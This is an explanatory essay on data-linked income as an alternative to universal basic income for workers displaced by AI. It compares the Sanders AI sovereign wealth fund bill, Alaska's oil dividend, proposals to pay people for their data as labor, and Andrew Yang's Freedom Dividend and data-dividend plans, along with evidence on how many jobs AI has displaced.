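# Data-linked income as an alternative to universal basic income for workers displaced by AI

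## What data-linked income is and how it differs from a flat basic income

Data-linked income is a payment to people based on their data, meaning the writing, pictures, recordings and records of behavior that companies use to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The data may be the reason for the payment, the source of the money or the basis for calculating each person's share. Supporters argue that if AI takes over tasks that employers now pay people to do, those people will need another source of income, and that in many cases their data helped to make the AI.

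Universal basic income (UBI), the better-known answer to the same worry, is a regular cash payment of the same amount to every person or every adult, with no conditions. A laid-off translator and a billionaire receive the same sum, and neither has to look for work or show that they earned it. The most familiar American version is the Freedom Dividend, a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, which Andrew Yang proposed in his 2020 campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination.

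The usual case for a basic income is that it gives people economic security. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, Mureithi (2026) starts from the fact that most people get their purchasing power through a job. If automation weakens that link, households spend less, businesses lose customers, and insecurity grows even while the economy can produce more. This argument does not depend on who made the machines or what they learned from.

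Two narrower terms come up often. A data dividend pays people out of revenue earned from data they produced. An AI dividend pays the public out of AI companies' revenue, profits or shares, and the term covers several quite different plans.

### How an AI model depends on training data

Most current proposals concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the program produces gibberish at first. The developer then feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

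At every point in the text, the program assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After "the nurse took the patient's", it might give "pulse" a lower probability than "bicycle". The person who wrote the sentence put "pulse", so the training procedure shifts all the program's internal numbers very slightly in whatever direction would have made "pulse" more likely. It repeats this trillions of times. By the end, the numbers capture spelling, grammar, many facts, and much of how people explain things and argue, all of which comes from training data that people wrote.

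Developers then refine the model by paying contractors to write and rate answers, and by giving it exercises that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems and programming tests. They also use text generated by other models. These stages need less new human writing, but they start from a model that learned language from people.

Two features of this process matter for anyone who wants to pay the people behind the data. First, the model could not exist without human writing, but one person's writing is worth almost nothing on its own, and removing a single blog would make no noticeable difference. Second, the finished model consists of adjusted numbers and contains no record of who contributed. When it answers a question about tax law, the answer doesn't come with a list of the accountants whose forum posts made it possible.

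### Justification, funding base and payout rule

A data-linked income has three parts. The justification is why people have a claim to the money. The funding base is what the levy applies to, such as words generated, revenue, profits or shares. The payout rule sets who receives the money and in what proportion. Any one of these parts can involve data without the others doing so.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders, combines a data-based rationale with a flat payment. Its official summary begins with the billions of books, videos, songs, photographs and social media conversations that companies used to train their models. The money would come from shares that the largest AI companies would transfer to a public fund. Everyone in the country would receive the same direct payment, so a songwriter whose whole catalog was used in training would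 get no more than someone who contributed no data.

The table compares this bill with a simple wage for data, the oil dividend that Alaska pays its residents, and the Freedom Dividend.

| Payment | Justification | Funding base | Payout rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Dividend | Protection against automation | A value-added tax on goods and services generally | Same amount to every adult citizen |
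| *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* | People's work trained the models | Shares in large AI companies | Same amount to everyone |
| A wage for data | Producing data is work | What AI companies pay for data | According to each person's contribution |
| Alaska's oil dividend | The public owns the oil | Oil revenue, invested | Same amount to every eligible resident |

A government could also pay writers and photographers according to how much of their work was used to train AI, and fund the payments from ordinary income tax. The justification and payout rule would then be linked to data, but the funding base would not. Or, without mentioning data, a government could tax AI companies simply because they have the money and send everyone an equal check.

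The choice between a data dividend and a basic income is often a false one, because a payment can be both. The Sanders payment has a data-based justification but a flat payout rule, so for recipients it is a small basic income of a little over $1,000 a year. Advocates of basic income also use arguments made for data dividends. Mureithi, for example, ends by calling for a fairer distribution of "the wealth we collectively help create". A displaced worker's payment depends on the funding base and the payout rule. The justification affects the amount only indirectly, through what voters and courts will accept.

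### The argument that AI companies owe people money

The general argument for linking payments to data appears in many versions. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, give a compact one. They list several reasons to spread AI profits widely, among them easing the burden of job loss, and then add a reason of a different kind: sharing the profits acknowledges, through compensation, the human labor and creativity on which the technology rests. Generative AI, they write, unlocks economic value in training data that people produced through "centuries of human effort". Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

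1. AI models could not exist without data that people produced.
2. Most of those people received no payment for this use of their data.
3. The profits go to a small number of companies and their owners.
4. Whoever profits from other people's work without paying for it owes them a share.
5. So the companies owe these people money, and when they pay it they are settling a debt and not giving to charity.

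Supporters tend to leave step 4 unspoken, and it carries most of the weight.

Step 1 holds for people as a group, but it doesn't give any particular person a claim of a particular size, because one person's data hardly matter. Step 2 depends on what counts as "payment". A newspaper paid its reporter a wage for the article, and a social network gave its users a free service, but both arrangements were fixed before anyone knew that the text would go into a product able to write articles. It is therefore hard to treat either as payment for that use.

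On step 3, the Sanders summary reports that the eight richest Americans, all of whom it calls AI oligarchs, have more than $2.9 trillion between them. But that total is their whole wealth, including what they made from online shops, cars and advertising. Worry about AI's gains going to a few companies is common inside the industry. Seger and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who said it would be a failure if a handful of West Coast companies got the bulk of AI's value. Users also gain from AI, often through free versions, so the step holds better for profits than for benefits in general.

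A skeptic should question step 4, because people profit from each other's unpaid work all the time. A doctor who learned anatomy from library books doesn't owe the writers a share of her salary, and a shop on a busy street owes nothing to the neighbors who draw the crowd. The skeptic can ask why a company that learned from public web pages should be different. The best answer is that the doctor reads a few hundred books and treats patients, which doesn't put the writers out of business, while an AI company copies nearly everything and sells a product that competes with the people who wrote it. This answer has some force for illustrators and translators, but much less for someone who wrote a product review online.

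If the debt is for centuries of human effort, many of the people owed are dead, and most of the living ones are not American. A national dividend would pay an Ohio resident who never wrote a line in public but not a volunteer in Nairobi who wrote encyclopedia articles for ten years. A national government can only tax and pay within its reach, but a dividend limited in this way depends on citizenship or residence rather than on who is owed.

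Supporters usually add the political claim that an earned dividend is more secure and more dignified than a transfer. They argue that politicians can cut a welfare benefit by calling the recipients idle, whereas people will fight for a dividend they regard as their own property and feel no shame in cashing it.

Yang also holds that his payment would carry less stigma than ordinary benefits, but according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), his reason is that everyone would get the money, so taking it would not mark anyone as poor. If he is right, paying everyone the same amount is enough to provide dignity, and linking the payment to data adds little. The claim about security is easier to check because Alaska has paid a dividend for more than forty years.

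### The Alaska Permanent Fund

Most proposals for a public dividend cite the Alaska Permanent Fund as their model. Oil companies pay Alaska for the oil they extract from large fields under state-owned land. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent investment fund. The fund buys shares, bonds and property, and since 1982 the state has paid part of its earnings to residents, including children, as an annual dividend.

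The fund held about $83 billion in September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and the Sanders summary puts it at over $89 billion. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, which the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025) said would reach more than 600,000 people. The 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 in energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). That averages $100 a month.

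Alaska's dividend has survived every change of government since 1982, but its amount is not secure. *Alaska dropped over $3,000 in each resident's bank account on Tuesday* (Thiessen, 2022) reports that Alaskans received a dividend of $2,622 that year, plus a one-time $662 to help with energy costs. Three years later they received less than a third of that total, though the fund had not collapsed. The legislature sets the amount and needs the same fund for other spending. Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the fund pays for 50 to 60 percent of state operations, and that the 2025 dividend cost $685.3 million, more than any department's budget except education and health. It also reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. So voters do seem to defend the dividend, roughly as the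 political claim predicts, but most effectively when an election is near. The dividend would be a poor substitute for a wage for a worker who had to budget around it.

At $1,000 each, the total cost of Alaska's 2025 payments implies about 685,000 recipients. The fund held around $121,000 per recipient and paid out less than 1 percent of that. Even if Alaska gave residents 5 percent of the fund each year, leaving nothing for schools or roads, each would get about $6,000 a year. Paying $1,000 a month at the same 5 percent rate would require a fund of $240,000 per person.

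The main study of the dividend's effect on employment is *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, published in 2022 by the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu. They compared Alaska with a weighted blend of other states that had closely tracked Alaska's job market before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of people in work, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people did cut back, but that spending from the dividends created jobs in local shops and services that made up for it. This is good evidence that a small annual payment does not cause a large fall in employment. The dividend was too small to live on, so the study cannot settle what would happen with one that covered living costs.

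Alaska's dividend is an imperfect precedent for data-linked income because it rests on public ownership of oil, whereas the argument for paying people for their data rests on labor. However, the state's original plan, from 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, and the state defended this partly as recognition of what long-standing residents had contributed. The US Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Zobel v. Williams* in 1982, so Alaska paid everyone an equal $1,000 instead. The ruling concerned length of residence and would not automatically bar a payment for data.

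### Need as a rival reason to pay

A critic can accept all of the above and still think that the argument about data is irrelevant, and that people who have lost their jobs should get help because they need it, whether or not they ever posted anything online.

If a company lays off a copywriter with fifteen years of articles on the public web and a call-center worker whose calls were never saved, both may have the same rent to pay. A payout based on data contribution would give the copywriter more and the call-center worker little or nothing. It would also keep paying a successful novelist who has lost no income. Some workers have both contributed data and lost income. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence, cites a study of one online freelance platform where, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had fallen by 2 percent and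 writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent. Writers had supplied training data and then lost work to the AI trained on it. But there is no reason to expect contribution and lost income to match across the whole labor market.

As critics of Yang's plan have pointed out, the objection from need also applies to a flat payment, which would send $1,000 a month even to people who are doing well. According to Stanford HAI, Yang replied that governments are bad at finding the needy: eight months after the United States authorized $46.5 billion in pandemic aid for renters, 89 percent of it had not reached anyone. This is a reasonable practical defense of paying everybody, but one slow program does not show that every targeted program must be slow. For generations, unemployment insurance has targeted people who have lost their jobs.

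A better defense of the data link is that it gives a reason to charge AI companies in particular, on the grounds that they owe a debt for the data they used. Need is a reason to help someone, but it doesn't determine who should pay. A policy could therefore use the data argument to justify charging AI companies, then distribute the money according to need, to people who have lost work. The difficulty is working out who those people are.

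### How many workers AI has displaced, and why nobody agrees

The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find new jobs and tracks the job cuts US employers announce. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, about 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That is 160 percent more than in the same months of 2025. The total number of cuts attributed to AI since 2023 is 214,218.

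Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs did their own count and got a similar number, 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). They also modeled the net effect on employment in the industries that AI affects and estimated it at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month as of June.

These numbers are small for an economy of this size. The Challenger figure for 2026 averages about 13,000 a month, while US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September alone (Lichtenberg, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, 2026). Unemployment was 4 percent in November (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Goldman's economists expect larger effects later, probably in a recession, and one of them estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9 percent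 of workers.

The counts may be too high or too low. Challenger records the reasons that employers give, and an employer may blame AI when the real cause is weak sales. The monthly figures suggest this happens, because they swing more than the technology did: 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data firm Lightcast, says that AI replacing workers en masse is something "we are not seeing" in the labor data. But the counts also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff, as when a company stops hiring or lets a team shrink as people leave.

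The stronger evidence of harm concerns the hiring of young workers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a review of the research, cites a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI since the release of ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022, a few months after the US central bank began raising interest rates sharply, and higher rates also discourage hiring. *How Much Labour Displacement* (2026) discusses Tucker's estimate of a 12.4 percent decline among workers aged 22 to 24, up to a quarter of which Tucker attributed to monetary policy. The title of another paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), raises a further objection about timing. In Denmark, the economists Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI adoption was not the main driver of the fall in early-career employment.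 The decline was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI, where it should have been largest if employers' use of AI were the cause.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* sensibly argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss is no excuse for failing to help workers now. But uncertainty is a problem for any payout rule that singles out people displaced by AI. Economists with millions of payroll records cannot agree on what caused a decline across a whole age group, and a benefits office would have to decide the cause for each applicant. A 23-year-old who had never been hired would have no layoff notice to show. An equal payment to everyone avoids these decisions but gives each person much less. A billion dollars comes to about $7,000 for each of the 142,393 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2026, but about $3 for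 each U.S. resident.

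## Data as labor: wages for the people who produce data

Data as labor avoids having to decide who has lost a job to AI. Its supporters hold that producing data is work and should earn a wage, so the money would go to anyone whose data a company uses. A translator whose clients had switched to translation software would earn something because the software learned from her translations, and nobody would have to establish why her clients left.

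The idea comes from Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft. In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* he argued that the internet had destroyed more jobs than it had created. One of his examples compared Kodak, which once employed 140,000 people, with Instagram, which had 13 employees when Facebook bought it in 2012. Millions of people had made Instagram valuable by posting photographs without pay. The comparison is a little unfair, since Kodak made film and cameras, while other companies made the phones Instagram's users took their pictures on. But the users did supply nearly everything people came to Instagram to see.

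Lanier proposed paying people a very small amount each time their data helped a company earn money. Slashdot's *If Data Is the New Oil, Are Tech Companies Robbing Us Blind?* gives his example of a dating service whose matching software improves with every new member. A member whose data later helped to match another couple would receive a micropayment. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* describes a version in which people set their own prices, high if they want privacy and lower if they want income, and billions of negligible payments might add up to a basic income.

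### Data as capital and data as labor

Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl later worked out the economics with three colleagues in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018). The paper contrasts "data as capital", which treats data as a by-product of shopping and chatting that belongs to whichever company collects it, with "data as labor", in which data belong to the people who produce them.

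| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | Companies | Individuals |
| Whose effort the money rewards | Entrepreneurs | Ordinary contributors |
| What people live on if AI takes their jobs | Universal basic income | Paid data work |
| Where people find self-esteem | Outside work | In being valued for their data work |
| The bargain online | Free services for free data | Organized bargaining over a price |

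Basic income thus appears on the capital side of the table, as the policy for a society where people have already decided that users contribute nothing.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues concede that the contrast is too sharp, because companies have to record and organize the data, and AI also needs programmers and computing power. But they insist that society chooses how to classify an asset, and point out that slavery treated farm work as the master's property. Comparing holiday photographs to slave labor is heavy-handed, but the example does support the narrower point that law and custom can change who gets paid. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues also openly suggest that Microsoft, where Lanier and Weyl both worked, could gain if people saw themselves as producers, because Google and Facebook relied more heavily on free data.

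### How a few buyers keep the price low

If data are valuable, someone should be offering to pay for them. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* attributes the lack of such offers to monopsony, a market in which one buyer, or a very few, can hold the price down. The textbook case is a town with a single mill. The owner could afford to hire more people at a higher wage, but would then have to raise everyone else's wage too. The mill therefore hires fewer people and pays them less than their work is worth.

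When there is only one buyer, how much less workers earn than their work is worth depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the amount of work offered rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If an extra unit of work is worth *v* to the buyer and the elasticity is *e*, the buyer's most profitable wage is *v* × *e* / (1 + *e*). With an elasticity of 4, workers get 80 percent of what their work is worth. At 0.5 they get a third, and at 0.1 an eleventh.

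Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks such as labeling pictures. The researchers varied pay at random and found labor supply elasticities well below 1, even though each employer was small and had many rivals. Early estimates from a Microsoft program that gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing were even lower. Google and Facebook have far fewer rivals, so they should have more power over the price of data.

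Internet platforms also have an advantage over a mill owner because the users who produce their data don't know they are working. Early internet companies attracted users with free services before they had a way to make money. Google and then Facebook made money by using data about their users to target advertising, and people came to see trading their data for free services as normal.

According to the paper, this arrangement also produces the wrong data. People with valuable skills have no reason to share their work, so companies collect the data users leave behind while enjoying themselves, or make them label things before they can enter a website. Porter (2018), in *Shouldn't you be paid for your data?*, gives the example of translators, whom a company could ask to upload their translations if it were willing to pay.

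But the low elasticities weaken this part of the argument. With an elasticity of 0.1, raising the price of data elevenfold, to its full value, would bring in only about 27 percent more data. People search the web to find things, and they would not search much more for a few cents. Paying for searches would mostly move money from companies to users, which might be good but would not do much for AI. The productivity argument is stronger for data that take skill and effort to produce. Even there the record is mixed, since developers built capable language models largely from free text and paid people mainly to refine them.

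### When one person's data replace another's

Besides monopsony, the overlap between people's data can also keep its price low. Suppose that 1,000 people have similar tastes in films, and that a streaming service would pay up to $1,000 to learn what they all like. Once 999 of them have shared their viewing histories, the last history adds almost nothing and might be worth a cent. The last person has little to gain from refusing, because the service can already guess what she watches. Each of the 1,000 is in the same position if the others share, so the service can offer everyone a cent and get $1,000 worth of data for $10.

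Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, prove a version of this. In their model, a company buys information about shoppers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The company has to compensate each shopper only for the harm her own disclosure does to her, not for what other people's data reveal about her or what hers reveal about them. As the number of shoppers grows, each one's contribution shrinks, and in the limit the company keeps the whole value of the information. Something similar applies to training data, since one person's explanation of how to change a tire is a good substitute for another's.

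This is a serious problem for data as labor, because two of its natural remedies stop working. One is to tell people what their data are worth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who sell cheaply are not making a mistake, because the rational price of one person's data is low given what others have already disclosed. The other is competition, which Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues call the first and most natural check on the big platforms. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) finds that competition between platforms does not correct the low price and may leave people worse off.

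### Data unions and mediators

Collective bargaining is the best reply. If the 1,000 film viewers negotiate as a group, the streaming service stands to lose $1,000 by refusing, instead of one cent. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues propose a data labor union that would control platforms' access to its members' data and could strike by cutting off that access. They think a strike might work especially well on a social network, where friends would press each other not to break it. The union could also certify the quality of data and help members produce more valuable kinds.

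Lanier and Weyl developed the idea in their 2018 essay *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, under the name "mediators of individuals' data", or MIDs. A MID would negotiate with companies, sell its members' data and handle terms of service for them. In *Changing my Mind about AI, Universal Basic Income*, the mathematician and Microsoft researcher Vi Hart explains that MIDs might be companies or cooperatives. One might pay less but protect privacy more, while another might pay well but admit only people with particular skills.

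A MID needs enough members to bargain effectively. If only 300 of the 1,000 viewers join, the service can buy data from the other 700 and infer the rest. Lanier has therefore suggested that belonging to some MID should be compulsory, or at least hard to avoid. But Hart also wants many MIDs to compete, and five MIDs with interchangeable members would undercut one another just as five individuals would. A MID's bargaining power depends on having something that outsiders can't replace. An association of most of a country's medical translators might therefore do well, whereas people with ordinary office experience would have much less to bargain with.

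It is also unclear who would set these bodies up. Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019) raises the question of whether Lanier expected mediators to emerge on their own. A strike can withhold only new data. Facebook needs current data on its users, but a developer that copied the public web years ago still has the copy.

### Who should own something that can be copied

Data are an unusual kind of labor because they are nonrival, meaning that any number of companies can use the same records at once without using them up. An hour of an accountant's time, by contrast, is gone once a client has used it. A person can therefore sell the same data to many companies, but each company needs to buy them only once.

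Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask who should own data. In their model, many firms make competing versions of a product, such as self-driving cars. Each firm's output is *D*^η × *L*, where *L* is its labor, *D* is the data it can use, and η measures how much data affect output. They set η at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by about 4 percent. Every purchase produces one new piece of data. A firm can still use the data it shares, so letting many firms learn from the same records brings large gains.

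Firms that own their data share little of it, because a rival that learns from the data may drive them out of business. They also use all the data they have, whatever their customers think about privacy. Consumers who owned the data would hold some back for privacy and sell the rest to several firms. The table shows the results of the main numerical example. Welfare of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be with 92.5 percent of their consumption in the ideal case.

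| Arrangement | Share of other firms' data that each firm can use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal allocation | 56% | 1 |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 0.995 |
| Firms own data | 13% | 0.925 |
| Law bans data sales | 0% | 0.396 |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, consumer ownership of data is very close to the ideal, and banning data sales is by far the worst option. The exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much, and they themselves say that their example is not a formal calibration. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The model also leaves out firms that use data to charge some customers more.

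Selling data may not give people an extra income to live on, because prices can rise by as much as they earn. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that Tesla's customers would pay more for their cars if they owned the driving data, though they could earn money back by selling it to Tesla's competitors. In the model, firms know that buyers can sell their data, so they raise prices by about 4.8 percent, and data sales are worth the same 4.8 percent. Consumers still gain, because wider sharing makes the whole economy more productive. But since people in this model produce data by buying things, a worker who loses her job and cuts her spending has less data to sell.

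### The $20,000 household

The best-known estimate of potential data wages comes from *Radical Markets*, a 2018 book by Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner. According to Porter, they calculated that a median household of four would gain $20,000 a year. They assumed that AI would make up 10 percent of the economy and that AI companies would pay two-thirds of their income for data, matching labor's share of income in the economy overall.

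The arithmetic is about right. Two-thirds of 10 percent is 6.7 percent of the economy, which in the United States in 2018 was nearly $1.4 trillion, or about $17,000 for every four people. In today's economy of roughly $31 trillion, the same share would be about $24,000 for every four people. It is also not an absurd estimate of the value of data. Jones and Tonetti's "casual guess" is that data account for no more than 5 percent of the economy, with 10 percent as an upper bound, although they count every kind of data that firms find useful.

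The two-thirds share is much harder to defend. Labor gets that share elsewhere because employers can't run a business without paying workers, but AI companies have mostly gotten data for free. Porter also reports the book's finding that the largest technology companies already spend 5 to 15 percent of their income on employees. If they spent another two-thirds on data, 18 to 28 percent would remain for computers, electricity, buildings and profit.

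Tech Liberation's *How do you value data?* (2019) tested the figure another way, after Lanier repeated it in The New York Times. People spent about an hour and a quarter a day on social media, so $5,000 a person a year worked out to $10.95 an hour, which the article considered too high. For comparison, Hart cites a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which most American workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than $5 an hour. Supporters can reply that monopsony holds those wages down, but they would still have to explain why scrolling through social media should pay twice as much as labeling data.

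The estimate is also an average based on equal shares, despite the reference to a median household. A wage for data would pay according to contribution, and a few people would probably contribute far more than most, which would leave the typical household with less than $20,000. Even with equal shares, a laid-off worker living alone would receive $5,000 a year, or $417 a month, compared with $1,000 a month from Yang's Freedom Dividend.

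### The case against basic income

Despite those figures, supporters of data as labor reject basic income as the main answer to AI, mostly because of what it implies about the people who receive it. Hart once found the combination of AI and basic income attractive, and in 2016 and 2017 worked alongside researchers who were studying it. The idea was that a company that replaced a worker with a machine would pay more tax, and the worker would receive that money as a basic income.

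Hart changed position after learning how much human work goes into systems that look automatic. ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures that researchers use to train and test AI, took 49,000 workers two and a half years to label. In an example from Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri's book *Ghost Work*, software failed to recognize an Uber driver who had shaved off his beard, so it sent his photograph to an on-demand worker, who confirmed his identity before he reached his passenger. Neither the driver nor the passenger knew a person had been involved.

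Hart concludes that AI often moves work out of regular jobs and into badly paid tasks or unpaid activity online. In Hart's view, a basic income would then support people on the grounds that nobody needs their work, while companies went on using it. The companies would keep most of the profit and return a little through taxes, and recipients would be expected to feel grateful. Hart suspects that $1,000 a month would be a cheap way for technology investors to avoid a revolt. Lanier and Weyl argue that data work could give people an income and a source of meaning when traditional occupations disappear.

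This argument has some merit. A person whose writing trained a model has contributed to it, so a policy that describes her as unneeded is factually wrong. Payment for data could also cross borders, as Hart notes, and reach a volunteer in Nairobi whom an American dividend would miss.

However, the argument ties people's dignity to the price of their data, and that price could fall. Hart wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence AI could ever do more than "efficiently collage together the intelligence of people". If developers come to rely more on computer-marked exercises and model-written text, data wages will shrink just when more workers depend on them. A basic income would not fall for that reason. Hart's own essay describes wanting an income that doesn't depend on other people's "wildly unpredictable valuations" of one's work.

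Hart takes a position between the two policies, suggesting that a basic income could be treated as a base wage for the data everyone produces, with better-paid data work available on top. Because the base wage would cover data that everybody has, such as demographic details and public records, it would amount to a basic income with a different justification.

### Lanier's argument since language models

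Lanier now prefers the term "data dignity", which *Data Dignity* (Lanier and Balwit, 2020) defines as paying people more often for the value they create online. He also has a newer argument for it, based on language models. In an interview for Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he describes AI as a collaboration of human data rather than an alien intelligence. He calls basic income unstable and hopes instead for an economy in which people earn money by contributing new kinds of creative work to AI.

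Lanier has also become more selective about whom to pay first. In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, he proposed tracing the people whose work most influenced a valuable output, which would require a reliable way to measure each person's contribution. He accepted that this might at first reward only a few special contributors, with others joining as unions and guilds took part. An illustrator with a recognizable style might earn well under this system, but a call-center worker whose recorded calls were among a million similar ones would probably get nothing for years.

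## Andrew Yang's proposals, from the Freedom Dividend to a tax on AI

Andrew Yang's best-known plan, the Freedom Dividend, would have paid the illustrator and the call-center worker the same $1,000 a month. Yang, an entrepreneur who had never held public office, built his 2020 campaign on that promise and on a warning that automation would destroy millions of jobs. He also argued that people own their personal data and should profit from it. He calls both payments dividends, but the money would come from different sources and go to different people. He has since proposed a tax on AI and several other plans.

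| Proposal | Justification | Funding base | Payout rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Dividend (2020 campaign) | Protection against automation | 10 percent value-added tax and savings on existing benefits | $1,000 a month to every adult citizen |
| Data Dividend Project (June 2020) | People own their data | Payments and legal settlements from technology companies | People who sign up |
| Tax on AI (March 2026) | Taxes should fall on what replaces workers | AI companies' revenue | Lower taxes on work, and a basic income |
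| Income top-up (April 2026) | Relief of poverty | No particular tax | Adults with less than about $35,000 a year |
| Noble Mobile (his phone company) | Less time on phones | Customers' own subscriptions | Customers who use little mobile data |

### The Freedom Dividend

Yang's concern about jobs came from friends in Silicon Valley. In Prof G Markets' *The AI Job Crisis Andrew Yang Saw Coming* (2026), a podcast interview, he says they expected AI to replace people in call centers, shops and eventually trucks. By his account, they didn't want to say so publicly because many were starting companies whose projections depended on displacing workers. He also believed that factory automation in states such as Michigan and Ohio had won Donald Trump the 2016 election.

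The main new source of money for Yang's payment was a 10 percent value-added tax, according to *Andrew Yang's universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019). Under such a tax, each business pays tax on what it sells and claims back the tax on what it buys, so the final customer bears most of the cost. Yang liked it partly because a technology company that reports little profit still has sales to tax.

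If prices rose by the full 10 percent, a person would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods before the tax canceled out the $12,000 payment. A laid-off worker who spent $30,000 would pay about $3,000 more and come out about $9,000 ahead.

The plan was much less generous to people who already received benefits, because they had to choose between their benefits and the cash. A mother who received $900 a month in food stamps and cash aid would gain only $100 by switching, and higher prices could easily wipe that out. If she kept her benefits, she would get nothing from the plan and still pay the tax. This is a weakness in a policy for people in economic trouble, and it came from the need to hold down the cost.

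Steve Fazzari, an economist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Jacobson that the payments would cost well over $2 trillion a year, about 10 percent of the economy. The new tax and the savings on other programs would reduce the net cost to about 3.3 percent of the economy, or roughly $700 billion in 2019. Fazzari thought extra spending by recipients would bring in some more tax, but closing the gap would have taken a great deal of it.

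Critics offered Jacobson two cheaper alternatives. Roger Noll of Stanford preferred to expand the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-wage workers, because moderates and conservatives might vote for it. But the credit goes only to people who earn something, so it doesn't help a worker who has lost her job and can't find another. Fazzari suggested that a program to create jobs might be better than cash. That would help the displaced worker if the government could find useful work for her that AI didn't do more cheaply.

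Neither the tax nor the size of the payment depended on data. Yang did connect the dividend to data in his speeches, where he pointed to Alaska's oil dividend and called technology the oil of the 21st century. He also liked to ask audiences whether they had received their data check in the mail. These lines gave voters a reason to feel entitled to the money, but someone who had never been online would have received the same $1,000 as someone who posted every hour.

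### Personal data as property

Data ownership was a separate part of Yang's platform. In October 2019 he published a policy paper arguing that the data each person generates "needs to be owned by them," as quoted in RetailWire's *Presidential candidate argues digital data is personal property* (2019). Owners would have the right to know how companies used their data and to protect it, and could agree to share it in return for part of the money it generated.

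Treating data as property differs from treating them as labor. Lanier wants to pay people for doing something useful, whereas an owner can charge for something that took no effort, as a landlord charges for land. A phone records its owner's movements while she sits on a bus. Calling that work would be a stretch, but she might reasonably say that the record is hers.

Treating data as property is difficult because much personal data involves more than one person. A message has a sender and a recipient, and a family photograph may show five people. A record of a shoe purchase involves both the customer and the shop, which needs it in case she returns the shoes. American copyright law doesn't settle these cases, because it protects the way people express things, such as the wording of a blog post, but leaves facts, such as a shoe purchase, free for anyone to use. A property law for data would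 have to specify who could sell each record and who could veto the sale.

### The Data Dividend Project

Yang left the presidential race in February 2020. In June he started the Data Dividend Project to turn people's claim to own their data into payments. It aimed to recruit a million people within a year and concentrated on California, which had the strongest privacy law in the country. People signed up on a website, which gave the Project "the ability to collectively advocate for your data rights," according to text quoted in Wyrich's *Andrew Yang wants people to get paid for data*.

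The California Consumer Privacy Act had taken effect that January. It gave residents the right to see what data a company had collected about them, to have it deleted, and to tell the company to stop selling it. They could also authorize someone else to opt out of sales for them. The law didn't require companies to pay anyone, but it let them offer money for permission to collect or sell data.

Together, these provisions suggest a way to bargain. An organization that represented a million people could tell a company that all of them would withdraw on Monday unless it paid them to stay. The threat was limited because a million people were only about one in 40 Californians, and the company could infer a lot about them from everyone else's data, a problem that data unions also face. Google and Facebook also maintained that they did not sell personal data. They kept the data and sold advertisers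 the chance to reach particular kinds of people, so an instruction to stop selling did not clearly affect their main business.

Yang spoke of people receiving $20, $50 or $100 a year for their data through PayPal or Cash App, according to TechNadu's *Andrew Yang Proposes the Introduction of “Data Dividends” in the United States*. He said they would tell their friends, who would then want money too, and people would start to see their data as valuable. In Matyus's *Andrew Yang wants you to get paid for your data*, he goes much further, saying that Californians who signed up could have money in days or weeks and that payments could eventually reach thousands of dollars a month.

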